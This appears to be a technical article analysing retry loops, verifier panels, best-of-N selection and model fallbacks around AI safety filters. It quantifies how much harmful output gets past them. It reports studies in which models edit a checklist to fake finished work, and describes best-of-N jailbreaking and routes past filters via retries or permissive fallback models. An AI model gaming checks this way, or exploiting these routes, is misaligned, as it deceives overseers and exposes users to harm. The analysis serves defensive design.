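Feedback can also lead a model to behaviour that independent attempts almost never produce. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave models a task they could score well on only by editing a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 independent attempts. When it could see its earlier attempts and scores and reflect on them, it did so in 2 percent of runs, and other models did so in up to 97 percent. A test that only repeats independent attempts could therefore miss the behaviour.

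More capable models gamed the checklist more often, whereas GPT-4 showed less reward hacking than GPT-3.5 on the essays. This may be because the essay writer could earn a better grade by writing a better essay, while the checklist task offered no honest way to succeed. A safety loop is closer to the essay task, because the model can normally pass the filter by refusing. If refusals also trigger retries, the model has no honest way to pass when the request is harmful, as in the checklist task.

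An evaluator's grades also depend on what it sees. In the essay experiment, the model's grades clearly differed from the human grades when writer and grader saw the same number of earlier rounds, but the difference was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. A separate copy of the grader that saw each essay alone gave grades close to those of the human readers. A filter in a retry loop should therefore judge each new answer without seeing the blocked attempts or its own earlier objections.

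### Starting from a clean context

A loop can avoid building up a history by discarding the failed attempt and starting a new conversation. The system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* does this only between rounds of improvement. Within a round, the model that writes the prompt changes retries a rejected change with the grader's objections still in its conversation.

Keeping a failed attempt in the prompt can also make the model repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six very small models on software commands that had just failed. When the models chose among four commands, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 6 percent before the attempt to 54 percent after they had seen the command and its error message. Most of the increase came from seeing the command's exact text, and telling the models not to repeat it didn't help.

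In a safety loop, repeating a blocked answer exactly would mostly waste an attempt. A close copy is more worrying because small changes in wording may be enough to get it past the safety check. Gumaan's models were much smaller than those in most applications, and the failures were technical errors, so the effect on blocked chat answers could be weaker.

Retrying from a clean start led to the most repetition in Gumaan's tests. The models always chose the most likely next token, so the same context produced the same failed command. Replacing the failed command with a short description of the error eliminated exact repeats. Gumaan concludes that the context has to change after a failure, but not by adding the failed text.

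A new conversation with a general safety reminder meets both conditions and doesn't show the model how to get past the filter. After a filter block, it is therefore a better default than asking for a revision or telling the model what the filter flagged. After a purely technical failure, such as an answer in the wrong format, describing the error is more useful and carries little risk, provided the loop has first checked that the answer wasn't a refusal.

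## Checking the draws and accepting one

After a retry, an application has two or more draws for the same request and must decide which, if any, to show the user. In most of the examples so far, the application accepts the first draw that a single filter allows. Other systems choose one draw and check only that one, score several draws and keep the best, or require several checkers to agree. Even with the same model and filter, the amount of harmful output that users see can differ greatly between these designs.

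### Four designs on one request

For the risky request in the earlier calculation, each draw has a 90 percent chance of being harmful, and the filter misses 10 percent of harmful draws and blocks 5 percent of harmless ones. The table shows how often each design would deliver a harmful answer to this request with up to five draws.

| Design | Harmful answer delivered |
|---|---|
| Choose one of five draws, then check only that one | 5.9% to 10.0% |
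| Check each draw and accept the first that passes | 31.2% |
| Check all five and deliver the best-scoring one that passes | 24.8% to 37.6% |
| Accept the first draw that two filters both allow | 3.7% to 31.2% |

If the application checks only the chosen answer, the filter can make only one mistake per request, so delivered harm can't exceed the 10 percent miss rate unless the application tends to choose answers that the filter misses. The lower figure applies if the application always chooses a harmless draw when there is one, and the higher figure applies if it always chooses a harmful one. The log contains only one verdict per request, so an auditor can't tell whether the four discarded draws were also harmful.

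Accepting the first draw that passes leaves a more useful record, because the log also includes the number of draws blocked before it. A reader still can't tell from the log which accepted answers were harmful.

Using a score to choose among the draws that pass delivers less harm than taking the first that passes if the score always prefers a harmless answer, more if it always prefers a harmful one, and the same amount if the score is unrelated to harm. The application can also count how many of the five draws passed, but only if it records the ones it didn't choose.

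With two filters, a harmful answer reaches the user 3.7 percent of the time if each filter misses 10 percent of harmful draws and their mistakes are unrelated. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the second filter adds nothing. When the filters disagree, the answer can be sent to a person for review, but a harmful answer that both filters miss looks like any other accepted answer. With two filters whose mistakes are unrelated, the user also gets the fixed message 59 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for one filter.

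### A loop in which checkers vote

The maths test described earlier used six checkers rather than one filter. In the general design, which Watts and Sokol call Repeated Checking with Regeneration, n checkers vote on each answer. The system delivers the first answer that at least k of them approve, with no limit on attempts. The checkers run at a temperature above zero, so their votes can differ.

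If each checker approves an answer with probability a, the chance that at least k of the n approve is

P(a) = Σ C(n, i) aⁱ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers out of n. Let b be the share of draws that are bad, and let a_b and a_g be the rates at which a single checker approves bad and good answers. The share of accepted answers that are bad is then

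b·P(a_b) / [b·P(a_b) + (1 − b)·P(a_g)]

The denominator is the chance that a draw passes. In the single-filter calculation's terms, b is the harm probability, P(a_b) is the panel's miss rate and 1 − P(a_g) is its false-block rate. If one check takes c times as much compute as one draw, the average compute per accepted answer, measured in draws, is (1 + nc) divided by the same denominator.

Watts and Sokol estimated these rates by checking each answer in a sample 50 times. On the maths question, a single checker approved 20.6 percent of wrong answers and 72.9 percent of correct ones. In the password test, one prompt got the bot to reveal something about the password in 11 of 50 trials. A checker approved 18.4 percent of these leaks and 95.3 percent of safe replies. They then ran the loop on each task until it had accepted 1,000 answers.

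| | Maths question | Password |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers in the first sample, unchecked | 62% | 22% |
| Draws needed for 1,000 accepted answers | 2,405 | 1,137 |
| Bad answers among the 1,000 | 156 (15.6%) | 32 (3.2%) |
| Block-once: bad answer delivered | 6.5% | 2.8% |
| Block-once: no answer delivered | 58% | 12% |

The last two rows show estimates for block-once, based on the draw counts as in the earlier calculation. On the maths question, the loop delivers 2.4 times as many wrong answers per request as block-once, but block-once leaves more than half the requests unanswered. On the password task, the difference is small because the panel accepted most draws the first time.

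The password result is less impressive than a fall from 22 to 3.2 percent suggests. The panel rejected 137 replies, only one of them wrongly, so the run contained 136 rejected leaks and 32 accepted ones, or 168 leaks in 1,137 draws (14.8 percent). The fairer comparison is between 14.8 and 3.2 percent, although the first sample had only 50 replies, so the gap between 22 and 14.8 percent could easily be chance.

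The checks also cost more than the answers. An accepted maths answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one. On the password task, where one check cost 41 percent more than one reply, the counts imply that an accepted reply cost about 10.8 times as much as an unchecked one. Watts and Sokol suggest running the checkers one at a time and stopping once the remaining votes can't change the result. If three approvals are enough, a safe password reply would need just over three checks on average instead of six.

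### Three approvals, not four

The figures from these runs fit a threshold of three approvals out of six, not the stated four. The table shows these figures recalculated from Watts and Sokol's approval rates.

| | Reported | If three must approve | If four must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: predicted share of wrong answers | 15.5% | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| Maths: predicted cost | 6.42 | 6.45 | 8.77 |
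| Maths: draws for 1,000 accepted answers | 2,405 (measured) | 2,340 | 3,180 |
| Password: predicted share of leaks | 2.2% | 2.2% | 0.35% |

A 2024 preprint of the work probably explains the mismatch. In it, Watts and Sokol defined k as the number of disapprovals that triggers a new draw. With six checkers and k = 4, an answer passes if no more than three disapprove, so it needs at least three approvals. The 2026 version redefines k as the number of approvals required but still gives it as four and reports the same password results.

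A builder who reads the paper and requires four approvals would get a stricter loop than the one Watts and Sokol tested. By the formula, requiring four approvals would cut the share of wrong maths answers by about three quarters, but it would take about a third more draws. It would also increase the share of correct answers that the panel rejects from 5 to 20 percent.

### Bad answers that checkers like

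As the password test showed, the formula is too optimistic when checkers like some bad answers more than others.

Suppose that one in five leaks is subtle and the rest are obvious, and that a checker approves subtle leaks 60 percent of the time and obvious ones 8 percent of the time. The average approval rate is 18.4 percent, as in the password test. If a panel of six requires three approvals, it passes 82 percent of the subtle leaks and fewer than 1 percent of the obvious ones, for an overall miss rate of 17 percent. The simple formula, which uses only the average, gives 8 percent. Subtle leaks make up a fifth of all leaks but 96 percent of those that pass.

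The password run shows an error of about this size. The panel passed 32 of 168 leaks, a miss rate of 19 percent, while the simple formula implies 8 percent. The predicted share of leaks looked closer to the measured share, partly because the run happened to contain fewer leaks than the first sample. With the run's own leak rate of 14.8 percent, the formula would have predicted 1.4 percent instead of 2.2 percent.

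The simple formula was almost exact on the maths question, probably because the checkers saw only the final answer and most wrong answers were the number the scripted user had insisted on. Open-ended harmful text is more like the password task, because the same harm can be worded in many ways.

Watts and Sokol's second estimator gives each sampled answer its own approval rate, a_j. With b_j equal to 1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one, the predicted share of bad answers is Σ b_j·P(a_j) / Σ P(a_j). They recommend this estimator when there is enough data. The choice of estimator matters most when the target leak rate is very low. For a target of one leak in a trillion accepted replies, the predicted cost is 41 times that of an unchecked reply with the simple estimator and 160 times with the second.

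Neither prediction is reliable at that level, because the estimates for the password task rest on 50 replies, 11 of them leaks. A type of leak that occurs once in 100 draws has a 61 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of 50. If checkers tend to accept that type of leak, it would make up most of the remaining failures.

### When stricter voting works

Watts and Sokol also prove that if the answer with the highest approval rate is safe, the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending on checks rises. The threshold, as a share of the votes, has to lie between the highest approval rate of any unsafe answer and the highest of any safe one. As the number of checkers grows, the share who approve each answer settles near its true approval rate, so every unsafe answer ends up below the threshold and at least one safe answer stays above it.

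In a safety application, the most preferred safe answer will often be a plain refusal, since a cautious checker has little reason to reject one. Very strict voting could then remove useful answers along with harmful ones and return mostly refusals, which would still count as success under the proof.

If the condition fails, stricter voting can do harm. Suppose 78 percent of draws are safe replies, which each checker approves 95 percent of the time. Another 21 percent are obvious leaks, which each checker approves 10 percent of the time. The last 1 percent are leaks hidden in a polite refusal, which each checker approves 98 percent of the time.

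| Approvals required | Leaks among accepted answers | Average draws per accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 22% | 1 |
| 3 of 6 | 1.7% | 1.3 |
| 20 of 20 | 2.3% | 3.5 |
| 100 of 100 | 22% | 168 |
| 200 of 200 | 87% | about 4,900 |

A small panel of checkers removes the obvious leaks. After that, no number of votes can bring the share of leaks among accepted answers below 1.3 percent, because hidden leaks pass at least as often as safe replies. Requiring more and more checkers to agree unanimously rejects safe replies faster than hidden leaks, and eventually most accepted answers are leaks.

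Watts and Sokol found that the condition held in both of their tests, but they acknowledge that nobody can guarantee it when there are so many possible answers. An attacker, or a model that has seen the checkers' objections, may search for answers that violate it. A builder can look for warning signs by taking the accepted answers that received the highest approval and labelling each as harmful or harmless, since more votes won't remove the harmful ones.

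### Why another vote may add little

Asking the same checker again and taking the majority verdict reduces only the random part of its error. If a checker approves a harmful answer 30 percent of the time, a single vote is often wrong, but a majority of 25 votes almost never is. If it approves the answer 98 percent of the time, the majority will almost certainly approve it too. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) makes the same point about a system that votes on proposed errors in mathematical solutions. Extra votes give a better estimate of the checker's usual verdict, and then performance levels off. Examining smaller pieces of each solution helped catch more wrong ones, but that gain also levelled off.

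Different models should share fewer mistakes than repeated calls to one model, but they still share many. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured this on a labelling task with known answers. In that 2026 paper, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1 percent, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

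n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and an average correlation (ρ) of 0.391, the panel's effective number of independent votes (n_eff) is 2.18. Adding similar judges raises n_eff toward 1/ρ, so it would stay below 2.6 however many were added.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure for ten judges that chose between pairs of answers. They were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. Changing the model family or prompt style didn't remove the shared errors either.

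If the two filters in the first table have the same correlation, ρ = 0.391, and each misses 10 percent of harmful draws, the chance that both miss the same one is 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.5 percent. Independence would give 1 percent. At 4.5 percent, five attempts at the risky request would deliver harm about 16 percent of the time. Neither panel was judging harmful text, so the real correlation between two safety filters could be higher or lower. A builder can measure it by running both filters on labelled harmful draws and counting how many pass both.

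A check that doesn't use a language model may repeat fewer of the same mistakes than another language model would. For the password bot, a few lines of code could search every reply for the password itself. This search would miss hints about the password, but the tone of a reply would not affect it.

### What more attempts can't fix

Stroebl and colleagues describe a ceiling on accuracy that no amount of computing can raise, because drawing more programs doesn't make an accepted one more likely to be right. Rejecting a correct program matters less than accepting a wrong one, since the system can draw again. There is no such ceiling if the checker never accepts a wrong answer. Software that verifies formal proofs comes close to this, but nothing comparable exists for harmful text.

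Because of this ceiling, a weaker model can't catch up with a stronger one by retrying if its accepted programs are right less often than the stronger model's first programs. Stroebl and colleagues found several models in that position relative to GPT-4o. Similarly, for safety, if one model's first answers are harmful less often than another model's accepted answers, switching to the first model would reduce harmful outputs more than giving the second more attempts.

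They also weighed the harm of a wrong program against the benefit of a correct one. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even if computing was free. When the harm was large enough, the best number was zero. For harmful answers, the ratio may well be far higher than four to one, although it depends on the application.

The wrong programs that passed the tests were also less likely to follow the prompt's naming and commenting rules, which the tests didn't check. Harmful answers that pass a filter may have telltale features too, and a second filter trained on the first one's misses might catch them.

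Later work has mostly tried to improve the checker. *T1* (2025) has small models use tools to help verify solutions, and proves for a simplified case that a less noisy checker makes the final choice more likely to be correct. *FUSE* (2026) combines several imperfect checkers without any labelled answers, and notes that a checker's strength can vary from query to query. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyses approximate checkers partly through their ROC curve, which plots the share of bad answers a checker accepts against the share of good answers it accepts. Raising a panel's voting threshold from three approvals to four moves the panel along its curve. The whole curve can shift if the panel adds a better kind of check, so it accepts fewer bad answers without rejecting more good ones.

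None of these results overturns the ceiling. A better checker raises it, and the ceiling disappears only if the checker accepts no bad answers.

### Picking the highest score

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers, scores each with a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) and returns the highest-scoring one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) showed that selecting too aggressively by an imperfect score eventually lowers the true quality of the chosen answer. The top-scoring answer is often one that the reward model overrates, and drawing more answers makes it more likely that the set includes one like this.

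Later papers describe the problem more precisely. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which the shortfall from the best achievable quality is at least proportional to the reward model's error times the square root of N, the number of draws. Going from 4 draws to 64 would quadruple that minimum shortfall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which over-optimising is bound to reduce quality, and proposes tuning how strongly the system favours high scores instead of always taking the top one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) fits a new law that accounts for how a reward model's accuracy depends on the number of comparisons it learned from. The law explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in tests that used a large model in place of human judgement.

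The test closest to a retry loop combines a safety filter with a reward model. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 714 prompts from three sets of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, removed the answers it classified as unsafe, and a reward model picked the best of the rest. A second classifier, from the HarmBench test set, then checked the picked answer. The table gives the share of picked answers that this second classifier labelled unsafe, excluding cases where no answer passed the filter.

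| Selection | Unsafe answers delivered |
|---|---|
| One draw | 9.1% |
| Best of 256, scored by Beaver | 13.4% |
| Best of 256, scored by Skywork | 6.8% |

The draws, filter and labels were the same for both reward models, so the difference comes from how they ranked the answers that passed the filter. With 256 draws, only about 1.6 percent of cases had no safe answer to choose from. In most of the failures, a safe answer had passed the filter but an unsafe one scored higher. This happened in 11.7 percent of cases with Beaver and 5.3 percent with Skywork. Some of the unsafe labels may be mistakes by the second classifier, but that wouldn't explain the gap between the two reward models.

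Wachi and colleagues also show how a rare filter error can lead to frequent unsafe outputs. Suppose that 1 percent of draws are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than every safe answer. The system delivers one of them whenever at least one turns up, which happens 4.9 percent of the time with five draws, 63 percent with 100 and 99 percent with 500. Most retry loops make only a few draws, so the effect would be small for them, but it could be large in a system that generates hundreds of candidates.

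One remedy is to limit the score's influence on the choice. Wachi and colleagues tested a method that makes high-scoring answers more likely to be chosen but doesn't always take the top one. In theory, this caps how far the reward model can amplify the filter's mistakes, however many draws the system makes, but it can't remove unsafe answers that have already passed the filter. With Beaver, the method's unsafe rate was closer to that of random choice than the rate from taking the top score was. With Skywork, the method did worse than taking the top score, at 8.7 percent unsafe against 6.8, because Skywork's scores favoured safe answers.

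In *Saffron-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama 3 8B with a method that makes it likely to comply, and used a small version of Llama Guard to score the candidate responses for safety. They set no minimum score, so the system always returned a response.

| Method | Harmful answers, first test set | Harmful answers, second test set |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Best-of-N by safety score | 28.5% | 58.2% |
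| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Choosing the safest-looking answer reduced harm substantially, and by more than either of two elaborate search methods with the same computing budget. Saffron-1, which scores many possible next tokens at once, did better still, but it gave harmful answers to 41 percent of the requests in the harder set. Choosing among candidates can't produce a safe answer when all of them are harmful. The answers were at most 32 tokens long, so the test covered only their beginnings.

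The two experiments suggest that a builder who wants to score several draws should first apply a safety threshold, delivering nothing if no draw reaches it, and should use a quality score to choose among the passing draws only after checking that it doesn't give harmful draws higher scores. Until that check is done, taking the first draw that passes is safer.

### Making models agree, or deliver nothing

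Inspecting an output can't reveal some kinds of harm, such as a secret message hidden in an image or a deliberate weakness in a long program. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses these harms with a method that compares how likely several models are to produce the same answer, without examining the content.

The builder supplies k models, an estimate s of how many are safe, and a maximum number of rounds, R. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It then computes the probability that each of the k models would have given that exact answer, and accepts it with probability

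(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If no answer passes within R rounds, the algorithm abstains, meaning that it delivers nothing.

Suppose there are three models, two of them safe. If the models assign an answer probabilities of 0.01, 0.008 and 0.0001, the algorithm accepts it 67 percent of the time, because two models could plausibly have written it. If a malicious model assigns an answer a probability of 0.05 and the other two each assign it one in a million, the algorithm accepts it 0.006 percent of the time.

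The chance of delivering an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", and the algorithm doesn't require anyone to identify the safe models. As in an ordinary retry loop, the limit grows with the number of attempts.

Fewer rounds mean more abstention. Kalai and colleagues measure the overlap between two safe models by summing the smaller of their two probabilities for every possible answer. With three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9 to the power R, which is 35 percent for 10 rounds and 4 percent for 30. If the safe models give an unsafe answer once in 10,000 draws, the risk is at most 0.1 percent for 10 rounds and 0.3 percent for 30.

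In a small test, one of three image sources hid a made-up credit card number in every image. Choosing a source at random would return a tampered image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none across 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37 percent with one round to zero with four. With 30 prompts, the true rate of tampered images could be as high as 12 percent. The hidden messages were also unusually easy for the method to reject, because the tampering source assigned zero probability to the ordinary sources' images.

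The main obstacle for chatbots is a lack of overlap between models. Two good models may give the same advice in different words, so the probability that both produce the same long answer word for word can be tiny, and the algorithm would then abstain almost every time. The method is better suited to short or tightly constrained outputs, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. It also offers little protection against jailbreaks that work on most models, because the models would then produce the same harmful answer.

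*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful, and proposes a version that is guaranteed to answer eventually. This version records how likely each failed attempt was to pass and tries to identify which models are unsafe for the task. But if every model tends to comply with a harmful request, the only safe result may be to return nothing, which this version cannot do.

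## Deciding when to stop and what to do instead

If a retry loop can end without an answer, its builder has to decide how many blocked outputs should make it stop. Repeated blocks are evidence that a request is risky, and a stopping rule can quantify that evidence.

### What a block reveals

In the 99-to-1 traffic example, the filter blocks 81.5 percent of draws for a risky request and 6.7 percent for an ordinary one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a request is risky after n blocks in a row:

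0.01 × 0.815ⁿ / (0.01 × 0.815ⁿ + 0.99 × 0.067ⁿ)

Before any block, the odds that the request is risky are 1 to 99. Each block multiplies these odds by 0.815/0.067, or about 12.2. One block raises them to about 12 to 99, or a probability of 11 percent. Two blocks raise the probability to 60 percent and three to 95 percent, matching the shares in the earlier table of requests that reach each attempt.

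The answer also depends on how common risky requests are in the first place.

| Blocks in a row | If 0.1% of requests are risky | If 1% are risky | If 10% are risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 11% | 57% |
| 2 | 13% | 60% | 94% |
| 3 | 64% | 95% | 99.5% |

Blocks from a more precise filter are stronger evidence. If the false-block rate were 1 percent instead of 5, a single block would raise the probability from 1 to 23 percent.

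The calculation assumes that each block is a new judgement of a newly sampled output. If the filter reads only the request, which stays the same on a retry, a second block adds no information.

A filter that reacts to a topic can also block harmless requests repeatedly. Suppose 1 percent of ordinary requests concern topics that the filter always blocks. Of the requests blocked three times, only 35 percent would be risky, and 63 percent would be harmless requests that the filter would block on every retry. Stopping would still be right, but treating the user as an attacker would usually be a mistake.

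### A stopping rule

Let L be the number of harmless requests that the builder would leave unanswered to prevent one harmful answer, and let p be the current probability that the request is risky. One more draw gives an ordinary request a good answer with probability 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931. It delivers harm with probability 0.09 on a risky request and 0.002 on an ordinary one. If refusals to risky requests count for nothing, another attempt is worth making when

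0.931(1 − p) > L × [0.09p + 0.002(1 − p)]

The table gives the value of L at which the two sides are equal, for traffic in which 1 percent of requests are risky.

| Blocks so far | Make another attempt only if L is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 320 |
| 1 | 71 |
| 2 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 0.57 |

A builder who sets L at 10 should retry after one block and stop after two. If L is 100, the builder should stop after the first block. If L is above 320, the builder shouldn't use this model and filter for this traffic. The builder only has to consider the next attempt, because each further block raises p and so can't make a later attempt more worthwhile.

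When L is 10, the best limit is three attempts if 0.1 percent of requests are risky, two if 1 percent are, and one if 10 percent are. A limit copied from another application may therefore be wrong even if the model and filter are the same.

Anthropic made a decision of this kind when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology requests at first because misuse could be catastrophic, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. That amounts to a very high L. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85 percent in its tests. The more precise filter helped harmless users without any extra attempts.

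### Users who ask again

A limit on automatic retries doesn't stop a user from sending a risky request again, whether it was refused or blocked. If the loop allows two attempts, each submission has a 16.3 percent chance of delivering harm, and ten submissions have an 83 percent chance of doing so at least once. Even under block-once, the chance over ten submissions would be 61 percent.

The application should count blocks across requests and recognise reworded versions of the same request. In explaining why it keeps data from its most capable models, Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Each variation may look unremarkable alone. Anthropic says these models need safeguards that work on a stored window of usage, which its launch announcement for Fable 5 set at 30 days.

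Some business customers don't allow Anthropic to keep their data. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a feature for these customers, monitors prompts and responses stored in the customer's own systems (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). It entered public beta in November 2026 (Kovacs, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, 2026).

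Repeated attempts can also cost money even when they are refused. Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output if the request concerned biology, the development of competing AI models, or extracting the model's reasoning. It does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It doesn't charge for such refusals in cybersecurity. The three charged categories are the ones where it measures few false blocks, so a block there is stronger evidence against the request.

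Users with harmless requests also retry after a block. Anthropic tells blocked users on its help pages that editing the message often helps. An edit can remove a phrase that wrongly triggered the filter, but it can also disguise a harmful request. A sensible response to several blocks from one user is to stop automatic retries for that user and have a person review the pattern before anyone suspends the account.

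The application has to store the count outside the conversation, because clearing the history would otherwise erase it. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase a message that a classifier has declined, or to clear the history, because the refusals will continue if they don't.

### What can follow the last attempt

A fixed message can't contain harmful content, but it doesn't help a user whose request was harmless. The application can at least explain what happened. Anthropic's refusals usually come with a short explanation that the application can display, such as that the request "could enable cyber harm". The user then learns which policy was involved but not which words to change.

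A human reviewer can distinguish instructions for stopping a frozen process from a threat, but human review is slow and expensive. If the application in the 99-to-1 example sent a request to a reviewer only after two blocks, the reviewer would see about 1,110 of 100,000 requests, of which about 440 would be ordinary. If it did so after one block, the reviewer would see about 7,450, of which about 6,630 would be ordinary.

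Anthropic uses human review mainly to approve organisations in advance. Security teams and life-science laboratories can apply to verification programmes that give them access with fewer restrictions. Each approval covers many requests, which saves work but also means that one mistaken approval affects many requests.

The application can also offer a narrower task. When a request asks Claude to reproduce its internal reasoning, Anthropic suggests asking instead for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result, and doesn't recommend another model to try. For the user who wanted to frighten a former partner, an application might offer to draft a polite request for repayment. The application should choose the narrower task itself and start a new conversation, rather than ask the model to tone down the blocked message. The new answer still has to pass the filter.

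The remaining option is to send the original request to another model.

### Anthropic's fallback to a less capable model

When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request, the developer's software receives a successful response marked as a refusal, usually with the policy area named. Monitoring that counts only errors will therefore miss refusals. Anthropic warns that retrying on the same model will usually produce another refusal, but it gives no rate.

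Developers who turn on fallbacks can let Anthropic choose the fallback Claude model based on the policy area, or pick one themselves from a list of permitted models. UK AISI says that Claude Opus 4.8 is the only permitted fallback for Fable 5. Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically unless the user turns this off.

The table combines Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

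| Flagged request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback, similar safeguards to Opus 4.8 |
| Developing frontier language models | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Listed among requests that may fall back | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

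Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about the last row. At the June launch, Opus 4.8 answered these requests, and the Fable help page still lists them with the others. The developer documentation, which also covers Fable, recommends no fallback for them, so these requests stay refused under the default setting. For Fable 5.2, released in November, Help Net Security reports the same cybersecurity and biology fallbacks as for Fable 5.1, with about 55 percent fewer blocks overall.

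Anthropic falls back to a less capable model because it can do less damage. Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's ability in biology, so it "cannot provide as much assistance to a malicious user". Anthropic also considers an answer from Opus 5 a far better experience for users than a refusal. Opus 5 has its own safeguards and may also refuse.

Once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic sends later requests that also allow fallbacks straight to the fallback model for about an hour. This is meant to avoid paying for attempts that would predictably fail. It also removes the risk that the first model could comply on a new attempt each turn during that time.

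If the application shows text as the model writes it and a classifier stops the first model partway through, the fallback model continues from the text already written. If the application waits for the full answer, Anthropic drops the partial text and the fallback model starts over. Waiting is safer because the user never sees the more capable model's unfinished answer and the weaker model can't build on it.

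Anthropic labels the answer with the model that wrote it. For requests about developing frontier language models, however, it originally planned to have Fable 5 give deliberately weakened answers without telling the user, which it expected to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (Fortune, 2026). After strong criticism, the company apologised and agreed to make the restriction visible, in a statement that the developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. A hidden restriction reveals less to an attacker, but a harmless user may rely on a bad answer without knowing that a better one was withheld.

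### When a fallback searches for permission

Switching to a different model can reduce harm compared with asking the same model again, but it can't reduce harm more than returning a fixed message. Suppose the filter has blocked the risky request, every model would comply 90 percent of the time, and a harmful answer from the first model counts as 100 units of harm.

| Next step | Chance of delivering a harmful answer | Harm per answer | Expected harm |
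|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed message | 0% | – | 0 |
| Same model, filter misses 10% | 9% | 100 | 9 |
| Less capable model, filter misses 30% | 27% | 10 | 2.7 |
| Equally capable model, no filter | 90% | 100 | 90 |

The less capable model gives three times as many harmful answers as the first model would, but causes less than a third of the harm. Counting harmful answers would therefore wrongly make it look like the more harmful of the two. Using the less capable model reduces harm only when the harm depends on capability, as it does with finding software vulnerabilities or designing a virus. It doesn't help much with threatening text messages, because a weak model can write them about as well as a strong one.

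Gateways, which pass an application's requests to many providers, leave this choice to the developer. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes a setting that resends any request that ends in a content-policy error to models the developer has listed, from any provider. In one example, a request goes from a deployment labelled "small-model" on Microsoft's Azure service to Claude Opus 5. The names are only illustrative, but if they are accurate, the request moves to a more capable model, the opposite of Anthropic's design.

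Before each fallback, LiteLLM checks that the user's key gives access to the new model and that the user hasn't run out of budget. Neither check compares the models' capabilities or safeguards.

A good argument for changing providers is that their filters probably make different mistakes, so a second provider may allow a harmless request that the first would block every time. For the same reason, the second may also answer a harmful request that the first would refuse. Suppose four models would answer a harmful request 2, 5, 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the application tries each until one answers. If their decisions are independent, the request gets an answer 66 percent of the time, regardless of the models' order. Such a chain is always at least as permissive as its most permissive model. LiteLLM's older example sends refusals straight to that kind of model, an "uncensored" one.

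LiteLLM keeps separate lists of fallback models for content-policy errors and for faults such as rate limits. A builder can therefore let requests move between providers during an outage but return a fixed message after a content-policy error. If the builder wants a fallback after a block, each model on that list should be less able to cause the harm and should have a filter whose performance the builder has measured.

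### What to record

The application should store every draw, along with the name of the model that wrote it, the settings and instructions it used, the filter's verdict and the attempt number. All attempts for one request should share an identifier, and so should all requests from one user. The record for the threatening message might look like this.

| Attempt | Model | Settings | Verdict | Delivered |
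|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Temperature 1 | Blocked | No |
| 2 | A | Temperature 1, safety reminder added | Blocked | No |
| 3 | B | Default | Allowed | Yes |

A log of accepted answers would contain only the last row, and the request would look like any other that passed. In the 99-to-1 example with up to five attempts, such a log would contain about 99,640 allowed answers. It would omit about 9,930 blocked draws, nearly half of them harmful, and about 360 requests that ended with the fixed message.

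Auditors can use attempt numbers to choose which answers to check. In the same example, answers accepted on the third attempt or later make up less than 1 percent of accepted answers but account for 28 percent of the delivered harm. The block rate at each attempt is informative even without labelled answers. Here it rises from 7 percent on the first attempt to 15, 52, 78 and 81 percent on the next four. It would stay level if all requests were equally risky and the settings stayed the same.

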